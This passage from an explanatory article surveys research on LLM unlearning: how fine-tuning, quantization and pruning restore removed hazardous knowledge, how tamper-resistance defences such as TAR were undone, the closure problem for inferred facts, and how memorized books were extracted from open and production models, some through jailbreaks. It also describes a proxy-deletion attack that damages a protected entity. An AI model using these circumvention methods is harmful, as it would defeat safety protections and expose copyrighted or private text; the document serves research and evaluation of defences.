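| Gradient ascent | 1.3 | 6.2 | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| Gradient ascent with retain term | 1.3 | 6.1 | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| NPO | 1.3 | 5.0 | 0.03 | 0.72 |
| SCRUB | 1.1 | 5.9 | 0.03 | 0.44 |

Part of the gain in WMDP scores may come from restored fluency rather than recovered knowledge, because the unlearned models often wrote broken text. The scorer also rated how relevant an answer was to the question, so a fluent wrong answer could raise the score. Giving the same extra training to a model never trained on the material would have shown how much of the gain to discount.

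The novel gives stronger evidence because nobody can infer the next 40 words of a novel from a list of facts about its characters. A high overlap must therefore come mostly from what the model had kept. Hu and colleagues had first fine-tuned the model to memorize the excerpt, so knowledge from fine-tuning isn't always easy to remove, even though two methods apparently succeeded with the invented birthdays.

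#### Why would related text help?

Hu and colleagues trace the effect to associations between tokens. Most unlearning methods make each token in a forget text less likely, but they don't necessarily break its association with the next one. If later training makes one token likely again, the next can become likely too.

Researchers tested whether fine-tuning could bring back unlearned text, using lists of common first names. Some lists contained the pair "Anthony Mark" several times, and the model memorized them. After unlearning, it never produced the pair. They then fine-tuned it on parts of the lists that stopped at "Anthony", so "Mark" never followed. When the original lists had contained the pair seven times, the model produced it in all of the tests after 17 steps of fine-tuning. With five repetitions, it did so in 97% of the tests, with three in 23%, and with one in none.

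The choice of text also made a large difference. Lists ending in "Anthony" recovered the pair every time, women's names did so 20% of the time, and Japanese text and gibberish each did so 9% of the time. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) suggests that the main reason may be syntax rather than topic, since text recovers more when its sentences are built like the forgotten ones. As a defence, it proposes paraphrasing the forget set so that unlearning covers more than one sentence pattern.

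*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers a more general explanation. Unlearning may change a model's outputs but leave intact the structure it built when it first learned the material, and related text can reactivate that structure. The theory covers only knowledge added by fine-tuning, so it can't yet explain the results for WMDP.

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether fine-tuning on unrelated text can restore unlearned knowledge. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), fine-tuning on a small number of relevant examples fully restored WMDP knowledge, while irrelevant examples didn't. Biology examples also restored cybersecurity knowledge, and vice versa, which suggests that the model suppressed both subjects in much the same way. By contrast, Łucki and colleagues undid most of RMU's effect with ten examples that contained no hazardous material. The result probably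 depends on both the unlearning method and the amount of training, so one failed attempt to restore knowledge with unrelated text is weak evidence that the knowledge was removed.

Hu and colleagues also had mixed results with RMU. After relearning, the model could choose the right option in multiple-choice questions, but they couldn't get it to complete sentences well. Relearning worked much better when they knew which layer RMU had altered.

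### Rounding and deleting weights

Some changes to the weights bring knowledge back without training on new text. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. With four bits, a weight can take only 16 values. Suppose these values lie 0.1 apart, and unlearning has moved a weight from 0.43 to 0.41. Both numbers round to 0.4, erasing the change. If most of the changes are that small, the rounded model will resemble a rounded copy of the original, which still has the knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove.

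A retain term can add to this risk because it tends to keep the weights close to their original values. People also quantize models for reasons unrelated to unlearning, so a user could accidentally undo the unlearning.

Pruning, which deletes selected weights, was one of the attacks Łucki and colleagues used to restore much of the RMU model's lost accuracy. *Beyond Forgetting* also found that pruning, removing directions from the model, and fine-tuning could all bring knowledge back, often to nearly the original accuracy. An attacker may use texts on the topic to choose which weights to delete, so pruning isn't quite as clean a test as rounding, which uses no information about the topic. Still, choosing which weights to delete is unlikely to give a model the answers to hundreds of questions.

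### Training a model to resist tampering

Because ordinary unlearning is so easily reversed, some developers train models to resist relearning. Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR), from 2024, first scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text, much as RMU does. It then trains the model against simulated attackers so that fine-tuning will have little effect. Its developers tested it against 28 attacks and reported that it withstood up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning.

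*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) repeated three of those attacks on the published model, running each five times with the original code but shuffled training examples. Before the attacks, the model scored about 25% on WMDP's biosecurity questions. In the original report, two of the attacks had failed completely and the third had raised the score to about 45%. In the repeated runs, all three raised it above 60% in at least one run, close to the score before unlearning.

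An average over many attacks hides this kind of failure. Of the 28 original attacks, 20 applied the same technique to the same dataset with different settings. An attacker needs only one success and can keep the best of five runs.

Qi and colleagues also found how TAR slowed some of the attacks. Fine-tuning began with extremely large updates, which probably broke the model before it could relearn anything. When they kept the early updates small, training went smoothly and the knowledge came back. The slow relearning therefore came from unstable training, and it would have been a misleading measure of whether the model had lost the knowledge.

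The researchers then fine-tuned the TAR model only on its retain set, the biology it was supposed to keep. This also restored much of its score on the hazardous questions. An earlier version's score rose from chance to over 45% without fine-tuning when the researchers put the questions in chat format and read its written answers. The later version fixed this but became oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

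Representation noising, a related defence, was supposed to keep a model refusing harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Qi and colleagues largely undid the defence by fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. In Deeb and Roger's split test, fine-tuning also recovered as much knowledge from a model with this defence as from the original model.

#### Aiming at directions that are harder to restore

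Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, investigate why relearning is so quick. They measured how the activations of Llama 3.1 8B vary across forget texts and ranked the directions by how much the activations vary along them. Unlearning mostly moved the activations along the few highest-ranked directions. Relearning often reversed more than 90% of that movement, but much less of the movement along lower-ranked directions.

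A simplified model of training gives the share of the change in direction $k$ that relearning reverses:

$$\text{recovery}_k \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,t}$$

$\sigma_k^2$ is the variance in that direction, $t$ is the number of relearning steps and $c$ is a constant. If $c\,\sigma_k^2$ is 0.1 for a high-variance direction and 0.001 for a low-variance one, 30 steps reverse 95% of the change in the high-variance direction but only 3% in the low-variance one.

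Their method, minor component unlearning (MCU), leaves the large directions out of the unlearning loss. They combined it with an earlier defence, CIR, which removes the large directions from the weight updates. The table shows results from Deeb and Roger's test on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, where the original model scored 57.6%. The last column gives the recovery score, with chance as the floor. MLP Breaking is another method that disrupts activations.

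| Method | After unlearning | After relearning | Recovery score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 91% |
| RMU + CIR | 28.0% | 50.5% | 78% |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 31.7% | 43.3% | 56% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 94% |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 26.0% | 52.0% | 83% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 37% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 20% |

The best combination is a large improvement and lowered MMLU only from 65.1% to 64.7%. With MLP Breaking, CIR accounts for most of the gain. MCU does little by itself but helps when added to CIR.

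It is harder to say how long the protection would last. Under the formula, changes in the small directions also disappear if training goes on long enough. With the invented numbers above, 95% of those changes would be gone after 3,000 steps. Xiao and colleagues argue that the training signal in these directions mostly cancels out, so longer training wouldn't reliably undo the changes. TAR's history is a reason to test that claim with attackers who know how the defence works and adapt to it.

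### Never learning the topic in the first place

O'Brien and colleagues avoided the problem by filtering the pretraining data. Their strictest filter used a list of terms to remove about 8% of pretraining documents, mostly to keep out text on hazardous biology. A less strict version ran some of the flagged documents through a classifier to determine which to keep. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, and the resulting 6.9-billion-weight models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests.

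The researchers then fine-tuned these models on scientific text about the filtered topics. The models still showed substantial resistance to this training after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. According to O'Brien and colleagues, fine-tuning could consistently undo earlier defences within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly disabled another defence, called circuit breaking, but left the filtered models' hazardous knowledge unchanged.

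Models that largely missed the subject in their original training are close to the baseline for the relearning-speed criterion, because they show how much training it takes to teach the subject to such a model. An unlearned model that matched them would fully meet the criterion, but someone with enough text and computing power could still teach it the subject.

The filtered models could still answer questions when the prompt contained a passage with the information. Adding circuit breaking prevented that, but no combination of defences resisted an attack that used both fine-tuning and such passages. Directly changing the activations also raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores, but not when the models rated each answer separately. The researchers suspect that this attack taught the models to spot clues in the answer options.

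A developer also has to choose the topic before pretraining. That may be practical for hazardous biology, but it doesn't help with a deletion request that arrives a year later unless the developer retrains the model. The experiments used fairly modest models, and even the unfiltered one reached only about 50% on the biosecurity questions.

### Is the standard too strict when nobody else has the weights?

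If a company keeps a model's weights private and doesn't let customers fine-tune it, outsiders can't carry out any of these attacks. Deeb and Roger accept that removal is more than safety requires, because a model could hold dangerous information and still resist every jailbreak. It would be unreasonable to reject a closed chat service just because 1,000 steps of hostile training would restore what it had forgotten.

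But the company will usually keep changing the model. It may train the model on newer text, teach it to use a tool, or round its weights to save money. The results with harmless examples suggest that any of these changes could bring back suppressed knowledge without an attacker. The company can deal with this by repeating its tests after every update, which is far easier than showing that no training could bring the knowledge back.

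Services that let customers fine-tune a closed model need a stricter test because, as Hu and colleagues point out, an attacker could use them to carry out benign relearning.

The test can also be useful for models that nobody will ever attack through fine-tuning or weight changes, since low recovery is indirect evidence that untested prompts would not bring the knowledge back either. High recovery in a closed model indicates that its safety depends on refusals, filters and control of the weights, and the company may reasonably decide that these protections are enough.

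Qi and colleagues compare claims about defences to the ratings for household safes. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe withstood an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A claim about unlearning could likewise state which changes to the model the evaluator tried, how much training they involved and how a model never trained on the material to be forgotten responded to them. For a closed service, those changes might include only the company's planned updates and the fine-tuning it sells, but for published weights the claim has to cover people who choose their own tools and can take as long as they like.

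## Must a model also forget what follows from a forgotten fact?

Deeb and Roger tested unlearning on facts where knowing some doesn't help infer the others. Most real knowledge is more connected, so a model can lose a fact completely and still give the right answer by inferring it from others it still holds. Whatever a model can infer this way is entailed knowledge.

Under the closure requirement, a model has forgotten a fact only if nobody can infer it from what the model retains. The name comes from logic. The deductive closure of a set of facts $K$ under a set of rules $R$, written $\Omega(K,R)$, contains those facts and everything the rules derive from them, in any number of steps. If $U$ is the set of facts the model has lost, the requirement for a target fact $f$ is

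$$f \notin \Omega(K \setminus U,\; R)$$

Suppose a model knows that Anna is Boris's mother, that Boris is Clara's father, and that Anna is Clara's grandmother. Clara asks the developer to make the model forget who her grandmother is.

| Facts deleted | Can the model still infer the grandmother? | What else it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Anna is Clara's grandmother | Yes | Nothing |
| The same, and Anna is Boris's mother | No | Who Boris's mother is |
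| The same, and Boris is Clara's father | No | Who Clara's father is |

Nobody asked the developer to remove either of the parent facts, and Boris might object if the model forgot who his mother is because of Clara's request. Deleting the rule that a father's mother is a grandmother would also block the inference, but then the model couldn't use it to work out anyone else's grandmother.

Deleting one fact can require deleting others that imply it. If the model also retains the facts that Clara and Daniel are full siblings and that Boris is Daniel's father, it can infer who Clara's father is, and from that who her grandmother is. A developer who chose to delete the fact about Clara's father therefore has to delete one of these two facts as well.

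### How much else has to go

In *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Wu and colleagues (2024) use "deep unlearning" for forgetting that meets the closure requirement. They measure it against minimal deletion sets, whose removal blocks every derivation of the target and which include no unnecessary facts. The original family example has two such sets, each consisting of the grandmother fact and one of the parent facts.

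An algorithm can find a minimal set of facts to delete by working backwards from the target. It deletes the target, finds every combination of retained facts that yields it, and deletes one fact from each combination. It then does the same for any deleted fact that the rules could restore, and puts back any fact it did not need to delete. Different choices of which fact to delete give different sets, and the number of sets grows quickly with the number of derivations. A target with ten separate derivations, each from its own pair of facts, has $2^{10}$, or 1,024, minimal sets.

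Recall compares the facts a model lost with the minimal set they match best:

$$\text{recall} = \max_{U^*} \frac{|U \cap U^*|}{|U^*|}$$

Here $U^*$ runs over the minimal sets, and Wu and colleagues approximate the maximum. Accuracy is the share of facts outside the best-matching set that the model still knows. Any group of deletions that blocks the inference must contain a whole minimal set, so if the true recall is below 100%, the target can still be derived. The later version of the paper has a separate measure of success.

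The experiments used 100 invented people with family relationships, birth years, birthplaces and jobs, along with 48 rules for deriving one relationship from another. Four models were fine-tuned on these facts, and unlearning methods were then used to try to remove 55 family facts, one at a time. The table gives average results for the two larger models. One of the methods, task vectors, overtrains a copy of the model on the target fact and subtracts the resulting weight change from the original weights.

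| Method | Recall with accuracy of at least 80% | | Accuracy with recall of at least 80% | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
| Gradient ascent | 75% | 73% | 77% | 72% |
| NPO | 70% | 44% | 69% | 74% |
| Task vectors | 58% | 48% | 64% | 63% |

No method averaged 80% on both measures. A variant of Eldan and Russinovich's method did worst, because its recall stayed low even at extreme settings. Wu and colleagues point out that a fifth of the other facts is a lot to lose in order to remove one. When the model had to forget only the target fact, gradient ascent could remove it with little loss of other facts. Deep unlearning is harder partly because it can require removing more than ten facts.

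However, the methods were given only the target fact, not the premises to delete, so they could delete those premises only as a side effect. The damage fits this explanation. When gradient ascent reached 80% recall on the two Llama models, the models kept more than 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family relationships. A method can therefore raise its recall by damaging family facts in general. The methods also lacked a retain term. To test whether deep unlearning is feasible, researchers could choose a minimal set themselves, use it as the forget set and protect everything else.

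*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) addresses the choice of which premises to remove by searching for the paths that lead to a target fact and cutting them. It contrasts this with knowledge editing, where someone changes a premise and checks the consequences. If Boris turns out not to be Clara's father, an editor has to check whether Anna is still Clara's grandmother. Unlearning starts from the consequence, and logic alone doesn't determine which premise to remove.

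### Likely inferences and reasoning in steps

Strict rules don't capture inferences that are only probable. Suppose the developer deletes the fact that Boris is Clara's father, but the model still retains the facts that Anna is Clara's grandmother on her father's side and that Anna has two sons. No rule identifies the father from these facts, so the deletion meets the closure requirement, but a guess between the sons will still be right half the time.

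*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) criticizes evaluations that rely on fixed rules. It represents the relevant facts as a knowledge graph, a network of people and things joined by relations, and gives each relation a confidence score. A powerful language model then reasons over the graph and judges whether the target fact has been forgotten. If a model is 90% confident that Anna is Boris's mother and 60% confident that Boris is Clara's father, the two facts together support the conclusion that Anna is Clara's grandmother with about 54% confidence, assuming the errors are independent. An evaluation that treated both facts as certain would overstate how strongly the model's remaining knowledge supports that conclusion.

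Such a judge may reason better than the model it evaluates. It can show what someone could work out by collecting the model's answers and reasoning from them elsewhere, but it may overestimate what the model itself would reveal.

A user can also have the model do the reasoning. The model may claim not to know who Clara's grandmother is, but answer "Boris" when asked for Clara's father and "Anna" when then asked for his mother. A model that reasons step by step can write down the father's name without being led to it, then use that name to predict the next step. Training against "Anna" as a direct answer to the grandmother question may have little effect on this step-by-step reasoning. However, if a model answers correctly when prompted to reason step by step, it may have derived the fact, or it may have bypassed the suppression of a fact it had kept all along.

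To separate these explanations, an evaluator can estimate how often inference alone should succeed:

$$p_{\text{expected}} = p_1\,p_2\,c$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are how often the model gives each parent fact when asked, and $c$ is how often it correctly combines two known parent facts for families whose grandmothers were never named in its training. If $p_1$ is 90%, $p_2$ is 50% and $c$ is 80%, the model should name Anna 36% of the time. If it names her 70% of the time, the original fact has probably survived. The estimate is rough because a model that knows one fact about a family is more likely to know another.

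### Forgetting every wording but not the neighbours

The experiments on indirect questions about real events mostly concern surviving facts. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, argue that forgetting has to extend to every way of asking for a target fact and stop before the facts next to it. Their dataset, SUITE, covers four topics, among them the Salem witch trials and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Each topic has 25 target facts and three kinds of question:

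- Direct: how many seconds after liftoff did the Challenger break apart?
- Reverse: which space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff?
- Indirect: after how many seconds did the disaster of January 1986 occur?

Every question comes in 15 variants, and a model counts as knowing a fact if any variant elicits it. The table shows the results after Peleg and colleagues used only direct questions to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model to forget the disaster. The last column covers harmless facts about the shuttle itself, such as the year of its first flight.

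| Method | Known from direct questions | Known from direct or indirect questions | Known from reverse questions | Other facts about the shuttle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92% | 92% | 100% | 44% |
| GradDiff | 0% | 12% | 8% | 0% |
| NPO | 16% | 28% | 92% | 16% |
| RMU | 4% | 80% | 100% | 0% |
| JensUn++ | 0% | 0% | 4% | 0% |

Each of the 25 facts is worth four percentage points, so including indirect questions raised the number of facts known after RMU from one to 20. The model forgot too little, because most facts about the disaster came back when a question left out the shuttle's name. It also forgot too much, because it could no longer answer any of the harmless questions about the shuttle.

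The indirect questions require several steps of reasoning, but they don't test closure. Nobody can derive 73 seconds from the knowledge that a shuttle was lost in January 1986. The model has to identify the event and then retrieve the number, which must still be in its weights. RMU's disruption seems to have depended on the name, since it occurred whenever "Challenger" was capitalized and never when it was lowercase, which is strong evidence of suppression.

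The reverse questions are weaker evidence. NASA flew only a few shuttles, so a model that never learned about the disaster could guess the right one, and it gets credit if it answers any of the 15 wordings correctly. Testing such a model would show how much of the score to subtract for guessing.

Peleg and colleagues then trained the models on SUITE's own data, which add reverse questions and examples just outside the topic. Some of these examples share a word with the target, such as questions about the Challenger Deep in the Pacific Ocean, and others share a sentence pattern, such as a question about how many seconds Usain Bolt took to finish the 100 metres. Nearly every method improved. Models trained with NPO now revealed 12% of the facts across all three kinds of question, down from 96%, but those trained with RMU still revealed 68% on direct and indirect questions together and 96% on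 reverse ones.

Peleg and colleagues' method, JensUn++, trains the model to refuse. After Llama had unlearned all four topics in turn, it revealed 3% of the target facts and answered 38.7% of the questions closest to the topics, down from 44% originally. A Ministral model lost more of these neighbouring facts, with the share it answered falling from 38.7% to 29.3%. Training examples can thus teach a model a fairly precise boundary for its refusals. The refusals also generalized to indirect questions, which were not part of the training. These results don't establish whether the knowledge is gone from the weights.

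People and other language models set the boundary by writing the facts and sorting the neighbours into 16 levels of closeness. Peleg and colleagues criticize another test with multi-hop questions, *The Unlearning Mirage* by Shah and colleagues (2025), for taking its boundary from a knowledge graph built by a model, which can put target facts in the retain set and facts to be retained in the target set.

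### Text derived from the forget set

A forget set may be a whole novel, with no list of facts to check. In *The Erasure Illusion*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2025) propose testing the model on new text derived from the forget set. They make much the same distinction between untraining and unlearning as Triantafillou and colleagues. They argue that copyright and safety often require removing whatever a model could learn from the texts, but that most evaluations test the model only on the forget set.

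In their motivating experiment, they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on twelve fantasy novels and related fan fiction, then used NPO to unlearn a novel published after the model's original training data ended. They then used Min-k% to score the fan fiction based on that novel. Min-k% uses the least probable tokens in a text to judge whether a model was trained on it. The further a sentence was from the novel in the model's internal representation, the more its score suggested that the model had not unlearned that sentence.

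But the fine-tuning data apparently included the fan fiction, so a model retrained without the novel would still have trained on the fan fiction, and its score should reflect that. The experiment shows that NPO's effect didn't extend to all the related text, which is a failure only if the developer also meant to remove the fan fiction.

Most forget sets don't come with fan fiction, so Jia and colleagues generate a substitute:

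1. Fine-tune a copy of the original model on the forget set.
2. Rephrase sentences from the forget set, favouring words that the copy finds more likely than the original does.
3. Push the new sentences away from the forget set in the model's representation.
4. Keep those that are fluent, far from their 100 nearest neighbours in the forget set, and clearly more likely under the copy.

They applied this to three language models and three forget sets: a novel, toxic comments and WMDP's biosecurity texts. Unlearning each combination with NPO and with RMU produced 18 models, which they scored with seven metrics. In 61.1% of the scenarios, the metric gave different results on the forget set and the derived sentences, usually indicating less forgetting on the derived ones.

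They count a disagreement when the average scores differ by more than half a pooled standard deviation. This threshold is fairly low, since two bell curves that far apart still overlap by about 80%. The derived sentences could also score differently in a model that was never trained on the forget set.

A deeper problem is that fine-tuning a copy of the model on one fantasy novel also makes much other fantasy prose more likely, including sentences it could have learned just as well from the other eleven novels. Jia and colleagues treat a rise in likelihood as a sign that the sentence should be unlearned. That makes sense for the novel's plot and characters, but unlearning the ordinary phrases of the genre would remove something the novelist has no claim to. The test is useful for finding text that an evaluation overlooked, but someone still has to decide which of it belongs to the target.

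### Damage that doesn't follow the logic

Unlearning can also spread to things that have no bearing on the target. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, trace this to superposition, the way a model represents different people or things along overlapping directions in its activations. Let $\tilde h_a^{(l)}$ be the representation of entity $a$ at layer $l$, after a correction that removes variation common to all entities. They count $a$ and $b$ as superposed if

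$$\cos\big(\tilde h_a^{(l)},\, \tilde h_b^{(l)}\big) \ge 0.9$$

in at least one layer. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way. An update that changes what the model holds about $a$ then tends to change what it holds about $b$, even if the two seem unrelated.

An attacker can exploit this overlap to damage a protected entity, such as a company's brand, without naming it. The attacker finds superposed entities that the developer is willing to remove and requests the removal of those proxies. The developer complies and checks only that the model has forgotten the proxies, so it misses that the model now gives wrong answers about the brand. Li and colleagues report that the attack worked in three knowledge areas and two model families, including cases where the attacker had only chat access and chose the proxies with a related model. Ordinary users could cause the same damage by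 accident. Li and colleagues also propose a defence that identifies the entities at risk before unlearning and restores them afterwards, and say that it recovers most of the damaged knowledge.

Unlearning a target fact also affects other facts whose representations overlap with it, but these may not be the facts logically connected to it. A method can damage an unrelated fact while leaving intact two premises from which the model can infer the target. More collateral damage is therefore not evidence that the model has forgotten what follows from the target or what implies it.

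### Where should the inferences end?

Closure becomes unworkable for well-connected facts. *Position* asks whether a model that must forget that Paris is the capital of France should also avoid stating that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. Under the closure requirement, the model must either avoid that statement or forget that the tower is in Paris, because the two facts together imply that Paris is the capital. The same applies to every other landmark in Paris. If the model knows that 1,000 landmarks are in Paris and also that they are in the French capital, it must forget at least one fact about each, or at least 1,000 facts in total.

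Many more facts make the forgotten one probable. The French president's residence, the parliament and most foreign embassies are in Paris, and anyone who knows how countries usually work could infer that Paris is the capital. Someone has to decide how strong a clue must be before the model has to lose it, because no fact about the world settles this. A request to forget Stephen King, another example from *Position*, also requires a decision about scope, since it could cover his life, his books, quotations from them, or the films based on them.

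Other inferences rest on general knowledge that nobody wants to remove. Someone with enough training can work out a good deal of hazardous chemistry from ordinary chemistry. A strict closure requirement would therefore mean removing textbook knowledge too, leaving the model of little use to students or doctors.

A model can also fail the closure requirement without ever having been taught the fact. A model retrained without any document that names Anna as Clara's grandmother would still learn about Boris from other documents and infer the relationship. Shumailov and colleagues' tiger example has the same structure, except that the user supplies the missing premise.

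The case for closure is strongest when a request is meant to protect someone. A woman who asks a company to remove her address gains little if the model still retains the fact that she lives above the only bakery in a named village. But the sensible remedy is to add that fact to the target knowledge, not to remove everything a skilled investigator could use to find her.

A weaker requirement avoids these problems by applying the elicitation criterion to indirect questions. The evaluator specifies the questions and how many steps of reasoning the test allows. The unlearned model must not reach the target more often, beyond a small margin, than a comparison model that has the same retained facts but never learned the target. It may still make inferences that the comparison model would make, but it fails if indirect questions can recover a fact that survived unlearning. If no comparison model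 exists, the estimate from the premises can serve as a rough substitute.

If the remaining inferences would defeat the purpose of the request, someone has to name the additional facts to remove and accept their loss. If Clara wants only the statement about her grandmother removed, the model can keep both parent facts. If she wants nobody to connect her with Anna, the developer has to choose a parent fact to delete, test that it has been forgotten like any other target, and count its loss as a drawback of granting her request.

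## Is it enough that a model stops reciting a text word for word?

Suppose a model can recite the first page of a biography of the invented composer Edda Lorne. After unlearning, it can no longer recite the page, but it still gives facts from it when asked, including that Lorne was born in Tartu and left the town after a quarrel with her father. This would probably satisfy a biographer who complained about copying, but it would not satisfy Lorne's family if they wanted the quarrel forgotten.

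Verbatim memorization is the ability to reproduce a training text word for word or nearly so. A model can lose this ability without losing the knowledge in the text, and vice versa, so these are separate targets for unlearning.

### How to measure recitation

The usual test splits a passage from the training data into a prefix and a suffix, often of 50 tokens each. The evaluator gives the model the prefix, takes the most probable token at each step, and checks whether the output matches the suffix exactly.

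An early paper on unlearning in language models, *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* by Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), used two measures that give partial credit. Memorization accuracy is the share of tokens in a text $x$ of length $T$ that the model ranks first when it has seen all the true tokens before them:

$$\text{MA}(x) = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \mathbf{1}\Big\{\arg\max_v\, p_\theta(v \mid x_{<t}) = x_t\Big\}$$

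Extraction likelihood lets the model continue by itself from every possible starting point:

$$\text{EL}_n(x) = \frac{1}{T-n}\sum_{t=1}^{T-n} \text{overlap}_n\big(f_\theta(x_{<t}),\, x_{\ge t}\big)$$

Here $f_\theta(x_{<t})$ is the model's continuation, and the overlap is the share of the continuation's $n$-token sequences that also occur in the rest of the real text. Jang and colleagues count a text as forgotten once both measures are no higher than their average on a baseline set of other texts, none of which the model trained on.

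Most chat services draw tokens at random, so Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, proposed using the probability of the whole suffix. For a passage $z$ with a prefix of $a$ tokens and a suffix of $j$ tokens, it is

$$p_z = \prod_{t=a+1}^{a+j} p_\theta(z_t \mid z_{<t})$$

Small changes in the token probabilities change this product a lot. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 0.99, the model reproduces the passage with probability $0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$. If each has a probability of 0.90, that falls to $0.90^{50} \approx 0.005$, or about once in 200 attempts. Unlearning that lowers each token's probability by nine percentage points makes exact recitation more than a hundred times rarer, but the model still gives "Tartu" a probability of 0.90 where the passage names Lorne's birthplace.

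Even the recitation is easy to recover in this example. A token with a probability of 0.90 is always the most probable one, so greedy decoding would reproduce the passage every time. Someone who drew 1,000 random samples would have a 99% chance of seeing it at least once.

Greedy decoding can also miss text that sampling would find. In one example from Hayes and colleagues, a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model ranked the correct token first for the first 36 tokens of a suffix but ranked the next one second, so the greedy output diverged from the original text. Random sampling still had a 16.2% chance of reproducing the whole suffix. An unlearning method could therefore pass the greedy test by demoting a single token.

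Sampling 17 times would give a 95% chance of seeing that suffix at least once. Sampling can also extract much more than greedy decoding across whole datasets. On 10,000 emails from the training data of a smaller Pythia model, greedy decoding extracted 1.3%, while sampling could extract 9.04% with enough attempts.

### Near copies

An exact-match test also passes a model that copies the text with one word changed. If the model that gives every token a probability of 0.90 returned to the text after each wrong token, the number of wrong tokens in 50 would follow a binomial distribution, and the chance of at most five would be about 62%. The model would recite the passage exactly in 0.5% of attempts and produce a near copy in most of them. Real models often don't return to the text after a wrong word, so the true rate of near copies would usually be lower.

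Near copies are hard to count because there are so many of them. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than $10^{12}$ passages differ from a given 50-token passage in at most two places. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) follow only the most probable continuations and add up the probabilities of those close enough to the original. This gives a lower bound on the total probability of a near copy and takes about as much computation as generating 20 samples.

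In a test of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on passages from Wikipedia, 1.42% of the passages were extractable word for word, and 2.57% were extractable if near copies counted. Counting near copies raised the probability of extraction for some passages from zero to more than 0.85. The probability of an exact match can be zero because a single token in the original, perhaps a misprint, is not among the 40 most probable tokens from which the model was allowed to choose. An evaluator who looked only for exact matches would have judged such a passage safe.

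Developers have also made the mistake of relying on filters that block only verbatim output. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) built a filter that blocks every exact match with the training data. The model still leaked training data when users asked for the text in a slightly different style, and sometimes even with the original prompts.

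### Wording and content in MUSE

MUSE, the benchmark built on news articles and a book series, scores the two targets separately. For verbatim memorization, it gives the model the start of a passage and compares the model's continuation with the original text. For knowledge memorization, it scores the model's answers to questions about the passages. Both scores use ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap.

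In MUSE's tests on news articles, a model unlearned with NPO and a retain term had almost stopped continuing the passages correctly, but its score on questions about them stayed closer to the original model's than to the retrained model's. The token arithmetic would lead us to expect this, since NPO lowers the probability of particular texts and a modest reduction is enough to end recitation. Gradient ascent and NPO without a retain term brought both the recitation and question-answering scores to zero, but those models could no longer answer questions about anything else either.

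*Position* points out that users of these two scores treat lower values as success without explicitly comparing them with the retrained model's scores. The retrained model would probably score above zero on both tests, so the lowest score isn't the best one.

### How much of a book can come out?

Novels are the hardest case for a developer who wants to stop a model from reciting text, because a popular novel appears many times in the training data, both whole and in quotations. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 open models to see how much of 200 books they could reproduce. They moved a window of 100 tokens through each book in steps of ten characters, used the first half of the window as the prompt, and calculated the probability that the model would continue with the second half. The table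 shows how much of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* lies in passages that a model reproduces with at least the given probability.

| Probability of the passage | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 1 65B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1% | 90.9% | 25.5% | 0.4% |
| At least 10% | 75.4% | 15.0% | 0.1% |
| At least 50% | 43.3% | 4.4% | 0.1% |

All three models were trained on a collection that contains this book. The researchers also got Llama 3.1 70B to write out nearly the entire novel from its first few words, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. Their program supplied the chapter headings.

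The share was much lower for most books. For *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors who sued Llama's developer, it stayed below 0.4% for every model. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6% of random passages from the whole collection. An unlearning test that averages over a large forget set could therefore give a result near zero even if the model could still recite one of the books in full.

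The length of the prompt also matters. About 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* was extractable from Llama 3.1 70B using 50-token prompts from the book, and nearly 80% was extractable using 800-token prompts. A developer who tested only short prompts after unlearning might miss most of the text the model could still reproduce.

Companies add refusals and filters to their commercial models. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to extract books from four such models in August and September 2025. In the best run for each model, they recovered 95.8% of the same Harry Potter novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They needed a jailbreak for Claude and GPT-4.1 but not for the other two. The settings differed between models, so these figures aren't a ranking. They tried eleven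 copyrighted books in all, and most runs recovered 10% or less.

The 4.0% result for GPT-4.1 is poor evidence that the rest of the book was missing from its weights, because the model refused to continue after the first chapter. Such refusals call for caution because *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that fine-tuning brings back word-for-word recall of copyrighted books. The models it covers include GPT-4o, which declines to produce long excerpts when asked directly.

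### Memorized or merely predictable?

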